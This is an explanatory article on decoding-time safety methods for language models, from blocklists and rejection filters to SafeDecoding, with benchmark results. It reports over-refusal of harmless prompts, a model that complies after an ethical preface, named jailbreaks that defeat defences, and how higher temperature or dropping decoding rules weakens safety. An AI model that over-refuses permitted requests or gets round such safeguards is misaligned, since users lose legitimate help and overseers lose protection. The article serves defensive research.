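# Decoding heuristics as a safety method for language models, and their limits

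## Where does decoding sit in the working of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into a reply. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines decoding as everything that converts a model's output distributions into output sequences at run time, and distinguishes it from training and prompt writing. Much decoding research aims at fluency, accuracy or speed. Some aims at safety, and changes which words the model picks, without changing the model itself, so that it refuses a dangerous request or avoids abusive language. The hand-designed rules that do this are called decoding heuristics. The approach is older than today's chatbots, since the survey lists a 2021 method for making earlier language models less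 toxic.

### One token at a time

Models work in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, give the underlying identity, the chain rule of probability:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. The text so far, including the user's request, is the prefix. At each step the network reads the prefix and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

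pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A decoding rule picks one token, the token joins the prefix, and the network runs again. This loop, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a maximum length (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *SafeDecoding*). In its ordinary form, the loop never revises a chosen token, and every later token depends on it.

Suppose a user has sent a harmful request and only three opening tokens are possible, "Sure", "I" and "Sorry", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, under a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to defeat a model's safety training. "Sure" dominated, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which tend to open refusals, were still among the most probable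 tokens. Safety methods that work on decoding depend on refusals remaining in the distribution, where the rule for choosing tokens determines how often the model produces them.

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so in the example every reply opens with "Sure". This choice is optimal only for the current step. Wang and colleagues point out that it can miss a very probable word that would have come after a less probable one. Plain sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about nine replies in a hundred would open with "Sorry".

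Temperature changes the distribution before a token is sampled, by dividing every logit by a number τ and then applying softmax. At τ = 0.5, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between the candidates.

| Token | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "I" | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that zero temperature amounts to greedy decoding and infinite temperature makes all tokens equally likely.

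Two further rules remove the least probable tokens. Softmax gives every token some probability, and *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes some incoherent output to this "unreliable tail". Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. With k = 2, the example becomes 0.73 for "Sure" and 0.27 for "I", and "Sorry" can no longer occur. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. The set grows when probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when a few tokens hold most of it. With p = 0.8, top-p sampling keeps both "Sure" and "I" at temperature 1, because "Sure" has a probability of only 0.67, but it keeps only "Sure"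 at temperature 0.5.

None of these rules was designed for safety, yet each one changes how often a model refuses. Raising the temperature can make a model less safe, so the table should not be read as advice to do so. In tests reported in *SafeChain* (2025), two small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, derived from its larger model R1 became less safe as the temperature rose. This is unsurprising, because a higher temperature makes improbable tokens of every kind more likely, including "Sure" where a model would normally refuse.

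### Where safety can enter

Developers can add safety measures at several points, from training a model to delivering its answer. The earliest is training. After a model has learned from a large amount of raw text, developers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using examples of good answers and human judgements of its output. The next is the prompt, where an operator can place standing instructions before the user's request. These instructions alone can change behaviour considerably. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's Llama 2 on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model fully refused 38% of them with its original standing instructions and 14% without them, using the same weights.

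Token choice comes after the prompt, and this is where decoding heuristics act, from simple blocklists of forbidden words to corrections that draw on a second, safer expert model. Some recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator can add to that text or steer it. The last point is the finished answer, which a guard model, a separate classifier, can inspect and block. (Researchers can also alter a network's internal activations while it runs. Wang and colleagues treat that as a category of its own, beside prompting and decoding.)

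Intervening at token choice is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Retraining a model with tens of billions of parameters is expensive, while a decoding rule leaves the weights alone and, according to Wang and colleagues, usually carries over from one model to another. A single number often sets the rule's strength. In *SafeDecoding*, a parameter α sets how much weight the expert model gets, and in a pilot study in *CARE* (2025), a similar factor controls the contrast between two models. An operator who finds the model too strict or too lax can change that number without retraining. Xu and colleagues also designed their rule to work on top of greedy decoding, top-k or top-p, whichever the operator already uses.

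"No retraining" is true only of the main model. Xu and colleagues leave it unchanged but fine-tune a copy to serve as the expert, starting from 36 harmful queries. Because the decoding rule is not part of the weights, it protects a model only when whoever runs the model turns the rule on, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the rule out.

### What makes a rule a heuristic

There is an exact answer to the question of how a model should choose tokens if its output must be safe. Write s(prefix) for the probability that the model, continuing from that prefix in its usual way, ends up with a safe text. The correct probability of the next token is then

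P(token | prefix, safe) = P(token | prefix) · s(prefix + token) / s(prefix)

This rule removes the unsafe texts and keeps the safe ones in their original proportions. The difficulty is computing s, which is a sum over all possible continuations. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the general form of this quantity the expected future potential and describes computing it exactly as typically intractable.

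*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a toy example of how a rule that only blocks dead ends, meaning digits that cannot lead to a permitted string, skews a model's output. The model writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and only strings with exactly one 1 are permitted. The three permitted strings, 001, 010 and 100, should each come up a third of the time. The rule leaves the first digit evenly split between 0 and 1 because both are still allowed, even though two of the three permitted strings begin with 0. It therefore produces 100 half the time, and 001 and 010 a quarter of the time each.

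A decoding heuristic for safety likewise replaces s with something easier to compute, such as a word list or a second model's probabilities, even though this introduces error. Wang and colleagues use "heuristic-guided decoding" for a narrower class of methods and list *SafeDecoding* under guidance by classifiers. *SafeDecoding* is still a heuristic in the sense used here, because it doesn't compute the exact distribution of safe answers.

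### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long thinking trace before its final answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, date the type to OpenAI's o1 series of 2024 and name DeepSeek-R1 among its successors. The training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many lines of reasoning and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, write generation in such a model as a product of two parts, which comes to

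P(trace, answer | request) = P(trace | request) · P(answer | request, trace)

The model generates its reasoning trace and its answer in the same loop, one token at a time, so a decoding rule can act on either. The trace is part of the prefix for the answer, so changing the trace can also change the answer.

Yang and colleagues sampled many replies to harmful requests from two of the small DeepSeek models. The great majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. In these models, the first word alone does not separate compliance from refusal the way "Sure" and "Sorry" roughly do in the three-token example.

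Many researchers expected the trace to make models safer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) describes the general belief that a model could use the trace to check a planned answer against its safety principles, but the paper's experiments call that belief into question. The trace can also be a hazard itself if users can read it. The *SafeChain* tests scored trace and answer separately on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. Both were safe in 41.1% of cases and both unsafe in 34.8%. Only the trace was unsafe in another 22.4%, and only the answer in 1.7%, though this last figure was 6.5% on a second set of harder prompts. Checking only the answer would therefore miss a good deal of harmful text, and checking only the trace would miss some harmful answers.

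### Two measures

Tests of safety methods need two numbers:

- attack success rate = harmful requests with which the model complies / harmful requests tested
- over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refuses / harmless requests tested

Röttger and colleagues point out that a model that refused every prompt would be perfectly harmless but useless. Real models have moved some way in that direction. Llama 2, for example, answered the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?" with a warning about illegal substances.

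The two numbers tend to pull against each other. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, ranked 32 models by how often they rejected toxic prompts and by how often they rejected harmless ones, and the two rankings correlated at 0.89. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, again find a strong coupling in newer models, which they tested on freshly generated prompts. Restated as failure rates, some of their results are:

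| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 0.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude-4.5 | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Phi-4 | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 44.5% | 0.0% |

Claude-3.5 has the best result in the first column, but it refuses nearly a third of harmless questions. Phi-4 does worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so the trade-off between them is not fixed, and a method may be able to improve one without worsening the other.

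Refusal rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable, because researchers count refusals differently. *EOPSA* (2026) counts anything short of full and direct compliance as a false refusal. By that standard, Llama 2's rate on the harmless questions rises from 38% to almost 60%, because it partly refused another 21.6%. The method of detecting refusals also matters. A simple one is to search for stock refusal phrases. Cui and colleagues found that on harmless prompts this came within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's classifications for one model and 1.2 for another. It is riskier on harmful prompts. Deniz and colleagues saw Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, add an ethical preface and then supply the harmful content in full. A search for refusal phrases could easily score such a reply as safe.

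Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, is the main thing to measure for rules written by hand. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several kinds of defence on harmless prompts. Defences built on a rule-based check, such as a filter for improbable wording, refused them most often, especially when the prompts were ambiguously worded.

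## What do word blocklists and rejected outputs achieve?

The simplest safety rule for choosing tokens is a blocklist. An operator lists words that the model must not produce, and at each step the rule sets their logits to minus infinity, so softmax gives them zero probability. The probabilities of the remaining tokens rise in proportion to their original values.

Suppose a model has written "The mayor is full of" and may continue with a swearword on the blocklist (probability 0.5), an insult missing from the list (0.2), or a harmless word (0.3). Blocking the swearword doubles the probabilities of the other two, raising the insult to 0.4 and the harmless word to 0.6.

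Longer words are more complicated to block because a model often writes them as several tokens. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) blocked only the token that would complete a listed word. Like the dead-end rule for binary digits, this rule acts only at the last step, so the model can write the beginning of a forbidden word and must then continue from that fragment with something else.

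The same researchers tried a softer rule, vocabulary shifting, which forbids nothing. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a table that gives each token i a number wᵢ for its association with non-toxic text. At every step the rule adds this number to the token's logit, multiplied by a strength β:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + β · wᵢ

If a model is choosing between an insult with a logit of 2 and a neutral word with a logit of 1, the insult has a probability of 0.73 without the rule. Suppose the table entries are −0.2 for the insult and +0.2 for the neutral word. At β = 3, the strength that Gehman and colleagues used, the logits become 1.4 and 1.6, and the insult's probability drops to 0.45. The table has one number per token regardless of context, so "kill" gets the same correction in a threat as in advice about weeds.

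### The test on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues tested both rules on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which it defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic and recorded how often a prompt produced at least one toxic continuation.

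| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Blocklist | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

PPLM, which uses gradients to steer the network's internal state, did best but took 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2. To save computing time, Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 texts per prompt with it, which probably makes its results look better because a smaller sample is less likely to include a toxic text.

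The blocklist did so little because text can be harmful without containing a listed word. The list held slurs and swearwords, but threats and many insults use ordinary words. Vocabulary shifting has a similar weakness. In one example, the shifted model continued a sentence about "idiots" by saying it was "time for both of them to be stabbed", which contains no swearword and scored 0.61. Some harmless-looking prompts also lead to abuse because they stop partway through an idiom, such as those ending in "full of". Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the steered ones, to produce at least one text scoring 0.9.

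If anything, the measurement should have favoured the blocklist. The paper notes that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and similar cues, so removing those words should lower the score even when the meaning stays hostile.

### Drawing again until a classifier accepts

In rejection sampling, the model writes a complete reply in its usual way, and a classifier scores it. If the score is good enough, the user receives the reply. Otherwise the system discards it and the model writes another.

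With a perfect classifier and unlimited patience, this procedure yields exactly the distribution of safe texts that is so hard to compute token by token. In the three-digit example, the system would draw whole strings and throw away the forbidden ones, so the permitted strings would come up equally often, at an average cost of 8/3, or about 2.7, draws per accepted string. Nobody has to calculate s, the chance of a safe ending. Real systems fall short of this because classifiers make mistakes and operators limit the number of draws. (The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) applies the same draw-and-check procedure to single tokens.)

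In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested rejection sampling on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their filter was BERT, an earlier language model, which they had trained on online comments rated for toxicity. The system drew up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score. They then scored the results with Perspective API, a separate toxicity classifier.

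With non-toxic prompts, the filter cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 from 0.44 to 0.05 on Gehman and colleagues' measure. The blocklist achieved a far smaller drop on GPT-2, and PPLM reached only 0.25 on the same model. The two classifiers may share some mistakes, since developers trained both on online comments, but the filter also reduced toxicity as rated by people in Welbl and colleagues' study.

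The filter was weaker with toxic prompts, where the figure fell from 0.87 to 0.31. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in a filter that kept the least toxic of ten GPT-2 outputs. They attribute it to the model, which rarely produced a non-toxic continuation of a toxic prompt. A filter can select only from what the model writes, so a system that must always return something will sometimes return toxic text.

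### Filter arithmetic

An imperfect filter can remove most toxic texts and still leave a user likely to meet one. Let t be the share of samples that are toxic, d the share of toxic samples that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless samples that it wrongly rejects. The toxic share of accepted texts is

q = t(1 − d) / [t(1 − d) + (1 − t)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of samples are toxic, and the filter catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 samples, the filter accepts 20 of the 100 toxic ones and 855 of the 900 harmless ones. So 20 of the 875 accepted samples, or 2.3%, are toxic.

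That is less than a quarter of the original rate. If 25 accepted texts are independent, the chance that at least one is toxic is 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, or about 44%, compared with 93% without the filter. To reduce that chance to 5%, the filter would have to catch about 98% of toxic samples while its false rejection rate stayed the same.

The share of accepted texts that are toxic also depends heavily on how many samples are toxic before filtering. If a hostile prompt makes half of all samples toxic, the same filter lets through 100 toxic texts and 475 harmless ones per thousand samples, so 17% of accepted texts are toxic. A filter would therefore look worse on toxic prompts even without any limit on the number of draws.

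The formula also converts the published figures into rates per text. If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, GPT-2's 0.48 chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would mean that about 2.6% of its texts were toxic. The blocklist's 0.43 would mean 2.2%, and Welbl and colleagues' 0.05 would mean about 0.2%. Real prompts differ in risk, so these conversions are only rough, but they show why a measure based on 25 attempts is strict. Such a measure is more suitable for a service that answers millions of people than for one person asking one question.

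### What the filters wrongly reject

In the worked example, the filter discards 45 harmless texts along with the 80 toxic ones it catches. The toxicity studies suggest that these 45 are not a random selection. If they were, discarding them would waste little besides computing time.

Welbl and colleagues ran Perspective API on tweets in African-American English, a group of dialects spoken mostly by Black Americans, and on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. It gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of the African-American English tweets and 15.4% of the White-Aligned English tweets. Some of those tweets may well have been offensive, so the gap alone does not prove bias. Texts that the unmodified model wrote in response to such tweets provide better evidence. By the automatic measure, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 0.72 after African-American English and 0.59 after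 White-Aligned English, but human raters gave the two sets almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10.

Much of this comes from the training data. Xu and colleagues point out that annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often appear in comments that annotators correctly marked as toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity. Both research groups trained their filters on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments.

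Xu and colleagues tested the effect on output by giving GPT-2 the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Crowdworkers compared the plain model's continuations with those from detoxified versions, one of which used the output filter. The detoxified versions produced less toxic text, but its quality was consistently lower after African-American English prompts, with the largest drop in staying on topic. GPT-2's own weakness in the dialect can't fully explain this result, because every comparison was with plain GPT-2, though the sample was small.

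Welbl and colleagues also measured lost coverage, meaning a reduced ability to model text about or by a particular group. They used loss, which is higher when a model gives real text a lower probability. The standard model had almost equal loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors, 3.412 and 3.414. When the researchers trained models on data with toxic documents removed, loss rose more for female actors than for male ones, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English.

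Those losses come from filtering the training data and do not carry over directly to a filter on outputs. For the version that keeps the best of four outputs, the increase in loss was small and similar across groups, between 0.09 and 0.13. This looks reassuring, but Welbl and colleagues show that the measure could hardly have come out otherwise. Suppose a filter almost never accepts a text about female actors, letting one through with probability ε. The loss per token on a text of n tokens can then rise by at most

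−(1/n) · ln ε

If ε is one in a hundred million and n is 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.18. A filter that almost completely blocked a topic would barely change the loss, because the penalty applies once per document and the measure averages it over every token.

High automatic toxicity scores also became less reliable as filtering became stronger. After Welbl and colleagues applied strong measures, human raters judged harmless most of the texts that Perspective API still scored above 0.75. When the researchers filtered both the training data and the outputs, the high-scoring texts included a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). Among high-scoring texts from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the standard model. Lowering the scores further might therefore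 remove more of the harmless writing about gay people without removing much abuse.

Blocklists are cruder and also remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues note that the keyword filter used on their model's training data removed harmless uses of some listed words.

### Filters on current models

The toxicity studies used models that only continued text. Today's assistants have had safety training, and much of the concern has moved from rude language to useful help with dangerous requests. Such help can be polite and contain few words that a blocklist would catch. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that keyword matching and toxicity filters can't reliably distinguish modern models' partial refusals from indirect compliance. The paper instead used two language models from different families as judges. Their ratings matched closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on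 harmful compliance, so recent measurements of what gets past a filter depend a good deal on which judge is used.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with a modern guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 3. The researchers drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model released in 2024, and filtered them with the guard. They then ran a second classifier on the answers that passed. When the system drew one answer and the guard accepted it, the second classifier labelled it unsafe in 9.1% of cases. The researchers treat neither classifier as the truth, so part of this figure is disagreement between the two. The figure is well above the 2.3% in the worked example, as expected when every request is harmful.

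Many systems also draw several answers, discard those that the guard rejects, and return the one ranked highest by a reward model, a separate model trained to score quality. With 256 draws, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose to 13.4% under one reward model and fell to 6.8% under another, although the answers drawn and the guard's decisions were identical. Wachi and colleagues trace the difference to ranking. More draws give the system more safe answers to choose from, but also more chances to find an unsafe answer that passed the guard and has an exceptionally high reward.

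Suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the guard and outrank every safe answer. The chance that N draws include at least one such sample, which then becomes the reply, is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or 63% at 100 draws and 99% at 500. Choosing at random among the accepted answers avoids this growth but does not correct the guard's errors.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to stop. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saffron-1*, protected Llama 3 8B by drawing several answers and keeping the one that a small version of Llama Guard rated safest. Against a strong jailbreak, about 50% of attacks still succeeded when the method used roughly 90 trillion arithmetic operations. With the same amount of computation, more elaborate searches, which call the guard repeatedly while building an answer, did worse, at about 70% and 80%. The simpler method calls the guard only once per answer, so it can generate more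 answers. The test used a small subset of harmful prompts and answers of at most 32 tokens, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact rates.

Production filters can do much better on a narrow target. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and which monitor an answer while the model is writing it. Earlier versions judged the output alone, but text can look harmless without the request that produced it, so a newer classifier reads both. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, about half the rate for the earlier system (13 in 695,000), though the counts are small.

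False refusals have fallen as well. The earlier system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while the latest one flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. These figures cover only one family of dangers, and what a general filter for harmful content should block is much less clearly defined.

A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder set. Chemists asking advanced questions would therefore face a far higher false-alarm rate than the traffic average. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the paper attributes them mostly to limited understanding of chemistry. This is more encouraging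 than if the cause were biased labels, because a larger classifier could learn that bias more accurately.

Dialect bias remains a problem in moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that moderation systems still react to wording when the harm lies in what people do with language. It cites a 2019 finding that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also describes text that resembles the dialect being flagged disproportionately. Both papers rely on earlier research for this point, so they are weak evidence about the newest guard models.

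Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for text in African-American English than for text in mainstream white English. The models also often scored the mainstream version of a text higher. A system that generates many answers and returns the one with the highest reward could therefore disfavour the dialect even if its guard model treated both versions alike.

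## How can decoding make safe words more probable?

Another group of methods shifts probability towards safe tokens before the model chooses one. Unlike a blocklist, these methods take the prefix into account. The exact rule requires s, the chance of a safe ending, and each method uses its own substitute for s.

### From classifiers to second models

PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Models (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020), starts from Bayes' rule:

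P(text | safe) ∝ P(text) · P(safe | text)

The language model supplies the first factor and a small classifier supplies the second. The classifier reads the network's internal state, H, and at each step PPLM changes that state in the direction that makes the classifier's verdict safer. Leaving out some scaling, the update is

H ← H + η · ∇ log P(safe | H)

where η sets the size of the step and ∇ is the gradient with respect to H. PPLM repeats the update several times and then computes the next token's probabilities from the altered state. Each repetition means running the network forwards and backwards again, for every token. This explains the 14 seconds per text in the GPT-2 test, 70 times as long as ordinary generation.

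*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) applies a related idea to the input. The method adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens until a commercial moderation service gives the reply a low harm score. It does not change the rule for choosing tokens, so it is not a decoding method. Its near-perfect results were scored by the same moderation service that guides the adjustments.

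GeDi (Krause and colleagues, 2020) avoids the gradients. It uses a small second language model that can write either safe or toxic text, depending on a label. Comparing how probable a text is under each label turns this model into a classifier. If the two labels are equally common, the simplest form is

P(safe | text) = P(text | safe) / [P(text | safe) + P(text | toxic)]

and the rule for choosing tokens becomes

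P′(token) ∝ P(token | prefix) · P(safe | prefix + token)^ω

Running the small model once with each label scores every token in the vocabulary, which takes far less compute than PPLM's updates. At ω = 1, the formula has the same form as the exact rule. The error comes from the classifier, which scores the text so far rather than how it is likely to end.

In the earlier three-token example, "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the classifier gives them safety probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At ω = 1 their new probabilities are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, and at ω = 2 they are 0.05, 0.43 and 0.52.

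DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses two extra models, an expert trained on non-toxic text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text. It adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

This has the same form as vocabulary shifting, except that the correction depends on the prefix. If the expert and the anti-expert assign "kill" the same probability in a sentence about weeds, the correction is close to zero. In a threat, the anti-expert should assign "kill" a higher logit than the expert does, which lowers the word's probability.

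Contrastive decoding can do without the separate expert. The main model takes that role, and the rule pushes its output away from that of a worse model:

z′ = z + α(z − z⁻) = (1 + α)z − αz⁻

The worse model may be a copy of the main model tuned to give harmful answers, or the main model itself with different instructions. The original version (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) was meant to improve prose, not safety. It used a large model and a small one, scored each token by log P(large) − log P(small), and considered only tokens to which the large model gave a reasonably high probability.

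That cutoff is necessary because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large. A stray token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 in the two models has a ratio of 100, while a sensible word with 0.6 and 0.3 has a ratio of 2. Without the cutoff, the rule would choose the stray token. Even with the cutoff, a strong contrast can lower the quality of ordinary replies.

ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses a reward model in place of a second language model. For each of the k most probable tokens it computes

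score(token) = z(token) + w · r(prefix + token)

where r is the reward and w its weight. If "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and rewards of −1, 0 and 1.5, then at w = 1 their scores are 1, 1 and 1.5, and greedy selection takes "Sorry". The method needs a reward for every candidate at every step, and it asks a model trained on complete answers to score fragments. ARGS also keeps each token once it has chosen it, though later systems combine the same scoring with rollback.

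### How SafeDecoding chooses a token

SafeDecoding again uses an expert model, but very sparingly. Xu and colleagues build the expert from 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud and weapons. The main model answers each query twice, and GPT-4 keeps only the answers that clearly refuse, which leaves at most 72 training examples. Fine-tuning on them takes less than a minute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights.

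The refusals come from the main model itself because fine-tuning on a public dataset tends to change a model's opening words. The two models would then share few likely tokens, and a rule that combined their lists might pick words that are ungrammatical or meaningless in context.

When a request arrives, both models rank the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding takes the top k from each list and increases k until the lists share at least c tokens (five by default). Only the shared tokens remain as candidates. Xu and colleagues expect the main model's top tokens to lead to varied, well-written replies and the expert's to lead to safe ones. A very small c would leave so few candidates that replies could become less varied and helpful.

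If p is a candidate's probability in the main model and p′ its probability in the expert, its new value is

p + α(p′ − p)

SafeDecoding then rescales all candidates' values to sum to one. At α = 0 the rule follows the main model, and at α = 1 it follows the expert. The default is α = 3, which extrapolates well beyond the expert's values.

| Token | Main model (p) | Expert (p′) | p + 3(p′ − p) | After rescaling |
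|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 24% |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 76% |

The expert on its own would still output "Sure" more than twice as often as "Sorry". The rule triples the difference between the models, which is enough to make "Sorry" more probable than "Sure". A mildly safer expert is therefore sufficient, but the rule also triples any mistaken difference on a harmless question.

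SafeDecoding does this for only the first two tokens, and the main model then continues alone with ordinary greedy decoding. Xu and colleagues say that applying the rule throughout would make replies too cautious and require running two models for every token. They rely on an earlier finding that a model usually gives a harmful reply once it has opened by agreeing.

### When the values turn negative

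The formula can produce numbers that are not probabilities. If the expert in the example gave "Sure" 0.50 instead of 0.60, the new value would be 0.80 + 3(0.50 − 0.80) = −0.10. In general the value is negative whenever

p′ < (1 − 1/α) · p

At α = 3, this happens whenever the expert's probability is below two thirds of the main model's. That should be common under a jailbreak, because the method depends on the two models assigning different probabilities to words such as "Sure".

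Xu and colleagues specify only that the method normalises the values to add up to one. Dividing by the sum would turn values of −0.10 for "Sure" and 0.65 for "Sorry" into probabilities of −18% and 118%. This does not matter under greedy decoding, the default in their tests, because "Sorry" still has the largest value, but a system that draws tokens at random needs a further step to handle negative values.

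One option is to set negative values to zero, which would give "Sorry" the whole 100%. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) suggest normalising SafeDecoding's values with softmax. This would turn −0.10 and 0.65 into 32% and 68%, so nearly a third of replies would still open with "Sure". An operator who samples replies therefore has to choose a method before a given value of α has a definite effect.

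### What SafeDecoding achieved

Xu and colleagues tested five open models under six published jailbreaks. They counted an attack as successful if a search of the reply found no refusal phrases. They also asked GPT-4 to rate each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Each cell in the table gives the figure without SafeDecoding and then with it.

| Jailbreak | Vicuna, attack success | Vicuna, harm | Llama 2, attack success | Llama 2, harm |
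|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 4.70 → 1.12 | 32% → 0% | 2.48 → 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 4.92 → 1.08 | 2% → 0% | 1.08 → 1.00 |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 4.66 → 1.22 | 18% → 4% | 1.18 → 1.14 |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 3.62 → 1.08 | 10% → 0% | 1.18 → 1.00 |
| SAP30 | 83% → 9% | 4.18 → 1.34 | 0% → 0% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Template | 40% → 5% | 3.63 → 1.44 | 0% → 0% | 1.06 → 1.02 |

Vicuna is the better test because Llama 2 already resisted most of these attacks. DeepInception still succeeded against Vicuna at least 88% of the time under each of six other defences, including rewording the request and asking the model to check its own output.

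On Llama 2, placing an example of a refusal in the prompt reduced attack success to 0% on all six jailbreaks, but it also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of ordinary tasks, from 6.38 to 3.96. SafeDecoding lowered that score to 6.07, and it lowered Vicuna's only from 6.70 to 6.63.

The expert alone did much worse than the combination. On Vicuna, it scored 3.46 on MT-Bench because it refused many harmless requests, and 18% of PAIR attacks succeeded against it, compared with 4% for the combination. When Xu and colleagues had the expert classify queries as harmful or harmless, 98% of DeepInception attacks on Vicuna succeeded, whereas none did when they used its token probabilities instead.

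The average time per token rose by only 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2 because the expert helps choose just two tokens per reply.

### Do the refusals hold?

Counting refusal phrases is an awkward way to judge a method that makes them more probable. The list of phrases includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and even "As an".

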